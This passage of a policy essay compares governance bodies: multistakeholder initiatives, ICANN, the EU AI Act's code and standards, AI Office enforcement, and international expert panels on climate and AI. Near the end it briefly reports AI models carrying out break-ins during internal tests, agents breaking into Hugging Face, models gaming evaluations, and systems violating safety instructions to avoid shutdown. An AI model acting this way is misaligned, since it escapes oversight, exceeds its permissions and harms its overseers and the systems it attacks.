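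ISEAL, an association of standards bodies, made a similar point in its *Response to MSI Integrity report*. It wanted more attention to the differences between initiatives and pointed to a research site with more than 700 studies of sustainability standards and similar schemes. In its view, such standards can prevent the worst practices, raise small farmers' profits and conserve trees. ISEAL and Freeman both have a stake in the model, but ISEAL accepts that standards alone can do only a limited amount for human rights.

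The method has limits that neither of them dwelt on. *The New Regulators* (2018), an earlier MSI Integrity report from the same project, cautioned that its database recorded whether an initiative had a feature, such as a complaints procedure, but not whether the feature worked. The 2020 study added interviews and closer reading, but it did not compare industries that had an initiative with similar ones that had none. Outside research on farming and forestry had mixed results. The evidence therefore shows that most initiatives could not demonstrate success, not that they failed.

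Amelia Evans, who led MSI Integrity, replied to Freeman that more money and outside pressure might bring small improvements. But she thought 30 years of trying was enough, because these bodies share power with companies and do not limit it.

The study's figures on disclosure matter more for AI institutes than its conclusion about human rights. An institute that only tests and advises doesn't need to compensate victims, but it does need to publish unwelcome findings. The study suggests that having every interest represented on the board does not guarantee this. Of the 27 initiatives with a complaints procedure, 20 did not tell the public how specific complaints had ended.

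### ICANN and the end of American supervision

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) has more power than any of these bodies. It is a nonprofit, founded in California in 1998, that coordinates the system matching internet names, such as those ending in .com or .org, to computers' numerical addresses. Businesses, engineers and groups of internet users take part in choosing its board, and governments advise it. The companies that run the endings need a contract with ICANN, so they cannot ignore its decisions, whereas members of the Partnership can ignore a report.

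For its first 18 years, ICANN also answered to the U.S. Department of Commerce through a contract for its central functions. American officials had expected to withdraw by 2000. In March 2014, the department announced that it would let the contract go, provided that no government or intergovernmental body took its place. ICANN's members spent about two years negotiating new bylaws that let participating groups jointly reject a budget or remove directors. Four American states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the contract ended on October 1, 2016.

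The Commerce Department, which later rewrote the mandate of the American AI testing center, gave up its authority over ICANN voluntarily, but only after others had agreed on who would hold the board to account. ICANN still has to obey California law, which mattered in 2020.

### The blocked sale of .org

Many charities and campaign groups use web addresses that end in .org. A nonprofit, the Public Interest Registry, has managed the .org domain since 2003. In November 2019 its parent, the Internet Society, agreed to sell it to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. The Internet Society would receive an endowment of $1 billion, and the registry would become a for-profit company with $360 million of debt.

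The registry's contract required ICANN's consent, which ICANN could not unreasonably withhold. ICANN at first showed little wish to intervene, and Silicon UK's *ICANN Halts .Org Sale To Private Equity Group* reports that in December 2019 ICANN said it did not have the authority to act. Over the next four months, protesters took a petition to its Los Angeles offices, ICANN received more than 30 letters, and its board held a public forum. California's attorney general sent a subpoena in January and urged ICANN in April to refuse consent.

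Ethos Capital and the registry offered to limit price increases until June 2027 and to create a Stewardship Council that could veto changes to the registry's policies on free expression and users' data. ICANN's board refused consent on April 30, 2020. One objection in ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) also applies to many company safety panels. The registry's own board would have to approve the council's members, so the owners could capture the council. The directors also worried about the debt and about investors whom the buyer would not fully identify. After the refusal, the parties ended their agreement, and the Internet Society announced that the registry was not for sale, according to Public Interest Registry's *Continued Stability for .ORG*.

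The refusal shows that a shared body can turn down a rich buyer and a well-connected insider, since the Internet Society had been part of internet governance for longer than ICANN had existed. But ICANN also had a contract that let it refuse, and California's attorney general, who had power over it, was demanding that it do so. The board wrote that the attorney general's letter alone did not decide the outcome, but Ethos Capital told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) that the decision set "a dangerous precedent" by giving way to outsiders with an agenda. In either account, the attorney general and the public campaign strengthened the board's position. The same California office later obtained the commitments that protect OpenAI's safety committee.

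### Decisions that take years

ICANN decided the .org sale in less than six months, but it extended its deadline five times, and its directors had about 30 briefings. Sullivan (2020), in *Our Work to Make the Internet for Everyone Marches On*, complained on behalf of the Internet Society that the vote had taken much longer than it should have. The delay helped the critics, because the sale might have gone through if ICANN had decided in December, when it was playing down its authority.

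ICANN often takes far longer. Its members began work in 2005 on a policy to allow many new web address endings besides .com and .org, and ICANN did not accept applications until January 2012. It scheduled the next round for 2026. Amazon applied for .amazon in 2012, and Brazil and Peru objected that the name belonged to the Amazon region. ICANN turned the company down in 2014, an independent panel found fault with that decision in 2017, and the board let the application proceed only in 2019. Arguing carefully over a name for seven years does little harm, but an AI institute that took that long to settle a testing standard would be writing it for models that nobody used any more.

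### Who sets the agenda and who can keep attending

A rich member can weaken a shared body by influencing which subjects it takes up, even without winning a vote. In October 2020, a week after a congressional subcommittee concluded that four of the largest technology companies were monopolies, Lyons told VentureBeat that the Partnership had done no research on how AI concentrates power in such companies. Three of the four had helped found the Partnership, and the fourth was Apple. The Partnership had started a project on sharing AI's economic benefits more widely, a related subject that was easier for those companies to discuss.

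This pattern does not prove that any company blocked the work, so it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. A small staff cannot study everything, and Lyons gave a reasonable account of how the Partnership chose its subjects. But the Partnership rarely discloses which members contributed to a given paper, so outsiders can't tell whether companies steered the choice. They could check if the Partnership published who proposed each project and who objected.

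Smaller members can also lose influence when the agenda is fair, because they run out of time and staff. MSI Integrity found that every initiative in its database decided by majority vote or by consensus. Campaigners who want a reform must therefore persuade companies, which can keep the existing rules just by prolonging the discussion. Each extra meeting costs a charity a larger share of its budget than it costs a multinational such as Amazon, which could afford to pursue one internet name for seven years. Some nonprofits left initiatives partly because of the resources that taking part consumed.

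Access Now left the Partnership on AI because it thought companies were not listening and wanted to spend its effort where it would achieve more. Its staff had attended for only about a year, so exhaustion alone cannot explain why it left.

The remedies differ too. Paying nonprofits for their time and setting firm deadlines would help them stay until a decision is made, but would not put a neglected subject on the agenda. To do that, the nonprofit directors need the right to start a project without the companies' agreement, and money from funders who do not sell AI. Requiring separate majorities of companies and nonprofits would give each side a veto over what the body adopts, but it would not help a group that can no longer afford to attend.

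## The European Union's AI code and technical standards

The European Union tried shared drafting under a law that set deadlines. By contrast, the Partnership on AI had no obligation to finish anything, and ICANN could extend its own deadlines. The AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, sets general requirements for AI developers and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice and technical standards. The code covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The standards cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or helps to run critical infrastructure. Companies, academics, campaigners and officials worked on the code and the standards, which were both late.

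### Writing the code of practice

The act required a finished code by May 2, 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, chose independent experts to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits 13 experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a critical report by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, says that more than 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest but counts fewer than 400 organizations as participants.

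The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final version appeared on July 10, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the rules it explains took effect. The code is not binding, but a company that refuses to sign it still has to obey the act. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes the code as guidance on existing obligations that adds no new ones.

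Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that the first signatories included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Anthropic also signed. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports that Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### Workshops for the companies

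The AI Act gave model developers a larger role than other groups from the start. It let the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, invite developers to help draft the code, while campaigners, academics and other companies could only support the work.

Developers met the chairs in separate workshops. The reported list of invitees had fifteen American companies, nearly half the total, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The other 350 or so organizations joined crowded online meetings. They submitted questions in advance through an app, participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Nobody could comment in writing during a meeting. Participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received the minutes of the developers' workshops, which the organizers had promised to share. Civil society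 groups got one workshop, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights group, said the organizers told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

The European Writers' Council had similar complaints and protested privately to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, about a "rushed procedure". Its secretary general, Nicole Pfister Fetz, asked for a list of participants but did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterward to find possible allies. Reporters Without Borders left the process.

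Google, by contrast, told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers, which was true by headcount. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the act had not required the AI Office to include civil society. The chairs disclosed the workshops in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), listing them among their sources of feedback with a public survey and the working group meetings, and said that feedback had led to substantial changes. The Commission did not answer the campaigners' questions before they published.

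The workshops are defensible, since a chair who wants to know whether a safety test is feasible has to ask the people who would run it. But that does not explain why the minutes stayed private. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* also reports that, in the last weeks of drafting, a few leading American companies had bilateral meetings and saw the latest text when others could not. The need for technical advice does not justify that access.

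The Commission had also hired consultants to help run the process. The lead firm, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, during this work. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. Participants said the consultants handled meetings and communications and summarized written comments for the drafters. Summarizing comments gives the consultants some influence, but nobody has produced an example of a slanted summary.

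### Two provisions, draft by draft

The code requires developers of the most capable models to look for "systemic risks" and reduce them. The second draft included large-scale illegal discrimination among those risks. Google and Microsoft sent papers to national governments asking, in identical wording, for the drafters to make it optional. In the third draft, the drafters moved it to a list of other risks for "potential consideration".

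According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, the drafters argued that a developer cannot know every use that others will make of its model, so the companies that build products on the model should answer for applications that infringe human rights. Rights groups called this a downgrading of fundamental rights. As a compromise, the final text still leaves fundamental rights out of the fixed list of systemic risks, but requires developers to compile their own list of risks that could be systemic, using a broad set of factors. A developer could therefore have to deal with discrimination, but the developer makes the first judgment about whether discrimination is a systemic risk.

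The copyright measures were also weakened. The second draft called for "copyright due diligence" on datasets that a developer obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft asked only for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about such data. Writers objected that they could not complain about a company's use of a particular book without being able to find out whether the company had used it.

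On these two points the companies got most of what they asked for, and the evidence of capture is stronger here than at the American testing center. The companies made a specific written request, and the drafters granted it in the next draft. Carpenter and Moss would still want proof that the request caused the change. The drafters' argument about downstream uses is reasonable whoever makes it, and the Commission itself wanted lighter rules. In February 2025 Virkkunen promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". The 13 experts did not work for the companies, but everyone involved knew that a voluntary code would be worth little without the big developers' signatures. Meta's chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its own participation.

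Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the act, said in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that developers had obtained "important concessions" but that legislators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final text.

There may also be a gap between the act and the code on reporting energy consumption. According to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, looked into this and other possible differences. In October 2026 she closed an inquiry into general-purpose models and energy by encouraging the Commission to fulfill the act's objectives on energy data.

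### Who writes the technical standards

For decades EU product law has set goals in legislation and left the engineering details to private standards bodies. If the Commission approves a standard, it becomes a "harmonized standard", and a company that follows it can presume that its product meets the legal requirements. In May 2023, before the AI Act was final, the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cyber security. CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards organizations, gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21.

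CEN and CENELEC do not publish the committee's membership, so the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory tried to reconstruct it. The group identified 143 people, mostly by searching LinkedIn (*Bias baked in*, 2025).

| Whom the identified members represent | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society groups | 13 | 9% |
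| Others | 29 | 20% |

The campaigners concluded that 55% of the committee members they identified came from companies or consultancies. The Commission put the true membership at more than 200, so the count missed many people. It may also overrepresent consultants, who have more reason than civil servants to advertise such work, although the campaigners saw no reason to expect bias in who mentions the committee online.

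In early 2025 the Commission told the campaigners that industry still made up the majority of the committee's experts. But in February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half, according to a questionnaire the committee had circulated in March 2025. The questionnaire counted only those who chose to answer, and an "independent" could be a consultant with corporate clients. The balance may also have shifted between the two counts. No list of the experts has been published, so nobody outside the committee can check the balance.

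Influence over the standards depends more on who writes them than on how many people take part. A person active in one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. National delegations hold the votes, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of them. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations. One expert recalled that people from seven countries supported the same view and turned out to have the same line manager. Trade unions, consumer groups, environmental groups and small businesses have EU-funded representatives who cannot vote, although the small business organization chairs the working group on risk and quality management standards.

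The Commission defends the companies' role by saying that the standards need technical knowledge and that companies will be the main users. It also rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI developer. That objection is fair, but it does not settle whether developers' employees should be able to keep their names and employers secret. The committee's code of conduct tells participants not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

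Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. Sixteen months later, in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Ombudsman Anjinho found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the content of standards before approving them, but suggested ways for it to push the standards bodies to be more open.

### A year spent on one international standard

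The committee lost more than a year to a dispute about quality management, the procedures a company uses to keep its products sound. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, large American technology companies wanted to reuse an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited. Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair, objected that the standard deals with organizations, while the AI Act regulates products.

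Risk also had different meanings in the two texts. In the international standard, it is mainly risk to the organization, so a company could weigh harm to people against its own lost profits. The act is concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The committee eventually agreed to go through the international text line by line, keep what fitted and depart from it elsewhere. The Commission separately ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the act's purposes.

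Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission approved the first harmonized standard under the AI Act, a new European text on quality management. A committee in which companies were probably the largest group had turned down the text that the companies preferred. But the companies may have benefited from the year's delay, because it helped to postpone the rules that the standards were meant to support. Some of the people interviewed suspected that the delay was deliberate. They offered no proof, and multinationals also have an ordinary reason to want a single worldwide standard.

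### The high-risk rules wait for the standards

The Commission's first request gave CEN and CENELEC until the end of April 2025 to finish the AI Act standards. That month, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that the two bodies expected to finish in 2026. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures the two bodies took in October 2025. A small group would finish the most delayed drafts. If a public consultation on a draft went well, the bodies would skip the usual formal vote and save any comments for the next edition. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members feared this would undermine consensus. The measures suggest that part of the earlier delay came from procedure rather than from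 the work of reaching agreement, though it is too early to tell whether the faster standards will be worse.

The EU also postponed the high-risk rules, through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, so that the standards could be ready first. Parliament approved the law on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* (2026), and the member governments followed on June 29. It took effect on July 27, six days before the rules' original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

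| Step | Original date | Actual or new date |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | May 2, 2025 | July 10, 2025 |
| First harmonized standard | April 30, 2025 | October 2026 |
| High-risk rules for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI inside regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

### What the time cost and what it bought

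Forty-one months passed between the Commission's request and the first approved standard. If METR's seven-month doubling time held throughout, AI agents could handle tasks nearly sixty times as long at the end of that period as at the beginning. This matters little for a standard on quality management, which describes how a company should organize its work, but it would matter a great deal for a standard that prescribed particular tests.

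One executive can act much faster than the EU. A single letter from the U.S. Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026, and Google closed its advisory council nine days after announcing it. The EU's fastest comparable step, taking the code from first draft to final version, took about eight months.

The code's slower route led most leading American developers to sign it while their own government was attacking European regulation. At the end of April 2025, Bloomberg reported that the U.S. mission to the EU had written to the Commission, calling the code too burdensome and pressing for a pause of the act. The code came out ten weeks later, and the obligations for general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

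The process also made a change of course harder to hide. The American center's partners learned of its new priorities from a revised contract. Postponing Europe's rules for high-risk AI required a published proposal, a recorded vote in Parliament and the approval of the member governments. Critics failed to stop the delay, but they knew what was being decided and who had voted for it.

The delay did provide stability, but companies and the public did not benefit equally. A company that had prepared for the August 2026 deadline got sixteen more months. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring system in 2027 will have to rely on older discrimination and data protection laws, because the act's new safeguards will not yet apply. The Ombudsman and the campaigners could examine how the standards were made but could not speed up their completion.

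### The AI Office and its first months of enforcement

The AI Office is part of the Commission and has no independence from it. The AI Act gives the enforcement powers to the Commission, which uses them through the office and decides the office's staff, budget and priorities. Virkkunen, who wanted a code without extra burdens, is also the politician who speaks for the office's enforcement.

Unlike AISI and the American center, the office has legal power over the companies' models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their availability, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A developer that disliked the office's findings could not simply stop cooperating. But the office has limited capacity. Days before the powers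 began, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is about a third the size of AISI's technical staff.

A scientific panel of 60 experts advises the office. Its members have more formal independence than the office's own staff. The act requires them to be independent of AI developers and forbids them to take instructions from anyone. They can send the office a formal alert if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission chooses the members and decides whether to act on an alert, so the panel cannot force an investigation. No alert has become public.

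The office used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests to August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, a Saturday, which may be the day the news came out. The office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. This second set helps the writers who had complained about the code, because it seeks information about training data that the writers could not get themselves.

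In October Virkkunen described the safety requests, which concerned the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the office had found the two companies' voluntarily published documents insufficient. In the same position, AISI could not have required the companies to provide more.

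Legal experts disagree about whether the act covers those incidents. One likely difficulty is that most of its duties concern models on the European market, while the incidents happened during the companies' internal tests. If the act does not cover them, the rules the EU spent years writing do not apply to the most serious AI incidents of 2026.

The Commission also plans to run its own tests. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission is building secure environments for examining the most advanced models and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. A spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their models under control, but would not say which models the Commission had asked about. As of October the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies. The news site Arab48 noted that the requests do not establish that anyone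 broke the rules. The Commission has not announced a fine under the act's rules for general-purpose models.

The office has therefore acted quickly, but its actions have not yet cost any company much or embarrassed the Commission. The Commission has reasons to be lenient with the industry, including that it wants the industry to grow. The Ombudsman has opened a case on a complaint from four civil society groups about an alleged conflict of interest in the Commission's choice of a special envoy for industrial AI (European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026)). Fining an American developer would also risk a trade dispute, since the Trump administration threatened tariffs in 2025 over European fines on American technology companies. The Commission still fined Google a total of €890 million in July 2026 under a different law, the Digital Markets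 Act.

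## International expert panels

AISI, the American center and the EU's AI Office each answer to one owner. An international expert panel answers to dozens of governments, so one government changing its mind is less likely to redirect it. The risk is that each government will object to the sentences it finds inconvenient, and that they will all accept only a mild text. There is more than thirty years of evidence from climate science about whether this happens.

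### How governments approve climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, reviews published research for governments. One of its assessments involved 782 authors, 66,000 articles and almost 200,000 review comments, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*. *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports* dates the first assessment to 1990 and the sixth to 2023. The sixth came about nine years after the fifth.

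In IPCC reports, scientists write long chapters and a short summary for policymakers, which is the part most people read. Governments accept the chapters as a balanced account of the subject without discussing each line, but they go through the summary line by line with the authors and must all agree to it (IPCC, 2024). Afterward, the authors may change the chapters only to make minor edits or to match the summary, and they must list those changes in writing. Diplomats' negotiations over the summary can therefore alter the chapters, but outsiders can see the changes in the list.

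Governments also comment on the outline, nominate authors and review drafts. *Politics of approval* describes the line-by-line session as their last chance to control what the report means.

In 2013 the hardest argument was over the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. *Changing climate change* reports that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, which was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved. The scientists who wrote the summary had heard rumors of the resistance and prepared for it, and the finding stayed in despite the delay.

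Ten years later, delegates from 195 countries argued for a week over the summary of the sixth assessment. *Contentious issues during IPCC's Synthesis Report approval* (Bose and Bomzan, 2023) reports that the meeting finished more than 48 hours late. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, which relied on the only news service allowed in the room, concluded that major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, had weakened the summary's message.

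These examples are not typical of the whole process. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared drafts with final texts and found that summaries usually grew during approval, by 17% to 53%. They shrank where a subject was politically sensitive and governments could not agree. Governments mostly added explanations and examples, but their cuts tended to fall on the subjects that mattered most to them.

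De Pryck and Hulme (2022) argue in *Governmental Approval* that approving a summary also gives governments ownership of its findings. A minister whose officials agreed to every sentence will find it hard to dismiss the summary later as the opinion of activists.

### Whether expert panels understate danger

Scientists may be cautious even before a government sees their draft. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

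Their main evidence comes from studies that compared old IPCC projections with what happened. In its 2001 report, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimeters a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimeters a year between 1993 and 2006. Summer sea ice in the Arctic melted much faster than the models had simulated. IPCC projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release, and leaving them out could only lower the projected warming.

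Brysse and colleagues think this pattern arises because scientists fear overstatement more than understatement. A general fear of being wrong would not explain it, because that should make scientists avoid both errors. They cite a warning by NASA scientists in February 1992 that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The end of the winter was unusually warm and no hole appeared. Conservative newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". A severe Arctic ozone hole did form in the winter of 2010 to 2011.

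The second example concerns the ice sheets of Antarctica and Greenland. While scientists were preparing the IPCC's 2007 report, parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than the models simulated. The IPCC scientists did not trust the models and had little other evidence, so they assumed that the ice would keep flowing into the sea at about the same rate. They projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimeters by 2100. Individual scientists soon published estimates of up to two meters. Several of the IPCC scientists said in interviews that they had made the best judgment possible at the time. Brysse and colleagues suspect that groups writing a consensus are more cautious than their members would be alone.

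Other climate scientists doubt that the pattern exists. Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, called the evidence "weak tea". He pointed to researchers who had predicted the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice, and said that critics attacked those forecasts because they lacked a basis in physics, not because they were dramatic. A fellow scientist replied in a comment that such forecasts were exceptions and that consensus writing plausibly favors the weaker claims everyone can accept.

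The IPCC has also overestimated climate change. Its first report predicted too much warming and sea level rise, as Brysse and colleagues acknowledge. In 2007 the panel wrongly predicted that the Himalayas would lose their glaciers within about 25 years. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* lists this error among the events that led the panel to change its procedures.

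Newer sea-level data are more favorable to the IPCC. In 1996 it projected a rise of almost 8 centimeters over 30 years, and the sea rose 9, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. But the projection understated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimeters, so the total was nearly right partly because other errors offset that one. *A comparison between regional sea level projections and observations* (2026) found that regional projections were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

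The evidence suggests that expert panels can miss a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure, as with the ice sheets, but it does not show that they always understate risk. It also does not show that governments cause the caution. Scientists made the 2007 choice about ice themselves, so removing governments from the drafting would not have changed the resulting number.

### The International AI Safety Report

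The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 wanted a shared account of the science of AI risk. Britain commissioned it from Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who later helped lead the drafting of the EU's code. An interim version appeared in May 2024, followed by two full editions, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) and a second by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

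Governments have much less control over this text than over an IPCC summary. Countries nominate an advisory panel that gives "technical feedback only". Drafts also go to civil society groups and to companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers use the comments "where appropriate". No government or company can block a sentence, because the writers jointly have full discretion over the content and the chair has ultimate responsibility for it.

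The British government has more influence over whether the International AI Safety Report continues than over what it says. It owns the copyright, and the 2026 edition lists nine people from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in its secretariat and five from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. Bengio wrote in the first edition that it had been important to him that the government agreed to the scientists' complete independence. That agreement protects the wording, and the report kept "Safety" in its title a year after ministers removed the word from AISI's name. No treaty or law obliges Britain to keep supplying staff, though it has so far.

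The rules in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) also cover disagreement. The writers should look for consensus and describe objectively where and why experts disagree, and they may record dissenting views if differences persist. The first edition's contributors said they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major". The writers usually present disagreement as a range of opinion without naming who holds which view. This is better than the IPCC's treatment of ice in 2007, when the numerical range left out the possibility that worried some experts most. But readers cannot tell whether the doubters are specialists on the subject or a government's nominee.

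The first edition was out of date when it appeared. Its writers finished on December 5, 2024, and in the weeks before publication OpenAI released test results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a note saying that the model had succeeded on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach. These experts had underestimated the pace of progress, though one case is not enough to show that they do so regularly.

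Bengio's team added two short updates in October and November 2025 because AI was changing too fast for a single annual report. The problem remained, as the second edition came out in February 2026, too early to cover the Claude Mythos model that AISI tested in April.

### Loss of control and bias in the two editions

Few risks divide AI experts as much as loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The 2025 edition recorded broad agreement that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for this. Some experts considered loss of control implausible in the following years, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm could be so great.

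In 2026, Bengio and colleagues also judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities, but added that the systems were improving in relevant ways, such as working on their own. They reported that models had become more likely to recognize a test and to exploit loopholes in it, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The warning grew stronger because the tests had become less reliable, even though the judgment about existing systems stayed the same.

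Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. People regained control, so the incident does not contradict the 2026 judgment, but it would probably have surprised an expert who had read only that judgment.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report had a chapter on bias, which the 2026 edition dropped along with the chapters on the environment, privacy and copyright. Bengio wrote that, after extensive consultation, the team had narrowed the report to focus on risks from the most capable systems and to complement the work of a new United Nations panel. Those are sensible reasons, but the change also suits the report's sponsor, the British government, whose ministers took bias out of AISI's remit about two weeks after the first edition appeared. Nothing public suggests that they asked for the same change in the report.

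Thirty countries nominated advisers for the first edition, including the United States, whose nominee came from the Commerce Department. The 2026 edition lists the other 29 as backers, including Britain, France, India, China and Saudi Arabia, along with the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy states. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords. This backing does not commit any government to the findings, since the authors say that the report does not necessarily represent any government's views.

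The American absence did not stop publication, because Bengio's team needs no government's agreement. Under the IPCC's rules, by contrast, a government that takes part can hold up any sentence it dislikes in a summary. The drawback of Bengio's arrangement is that the US government, which has authority over most of the leading developers, can ignore a report that its officials did not help to shape.

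### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a panel with a firmer legal basis, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, without a vote. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the panel's rules. The secretary-general holds an open call and recommends 40 experts, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. UN staff cannot serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

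The General Assembly voted on the panel's proposed members in February 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favor. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate" and objected to any UN attempt to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did Russia and China.

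Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing close links with Russian state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Britain urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for handling differences of opinion. Two American scientists joined the panel despite their government's vote.

The members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner from the Philippines, as co-chairs. The members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on July 1. The United Nations (2026) says the first comprehensive report is due in 2027, and Mila says it will inform a meeting of governments in New York that May.

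| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts? | The IPCC, largely from governments' nominees | The chair leads an independent team; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list |
| Who approves the text? | All member governments, line by line for the summary | The writers, under the chair | The panel's members |
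| Can one government block a finding? | It can hold up the summary | No | No |
| Time between main reports | Five to nine years | About a year | One year, by its mandate |

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) shows that experts from rival countries can agree on alarming findings. The panel, whose members come from the United States, China, Russia and Iran, among others, took about three months to agree on the report. They wrote that the gap between AI's abilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", that reliable ways of keeping control over highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. They also warned that a concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could undermine democratic accountability.

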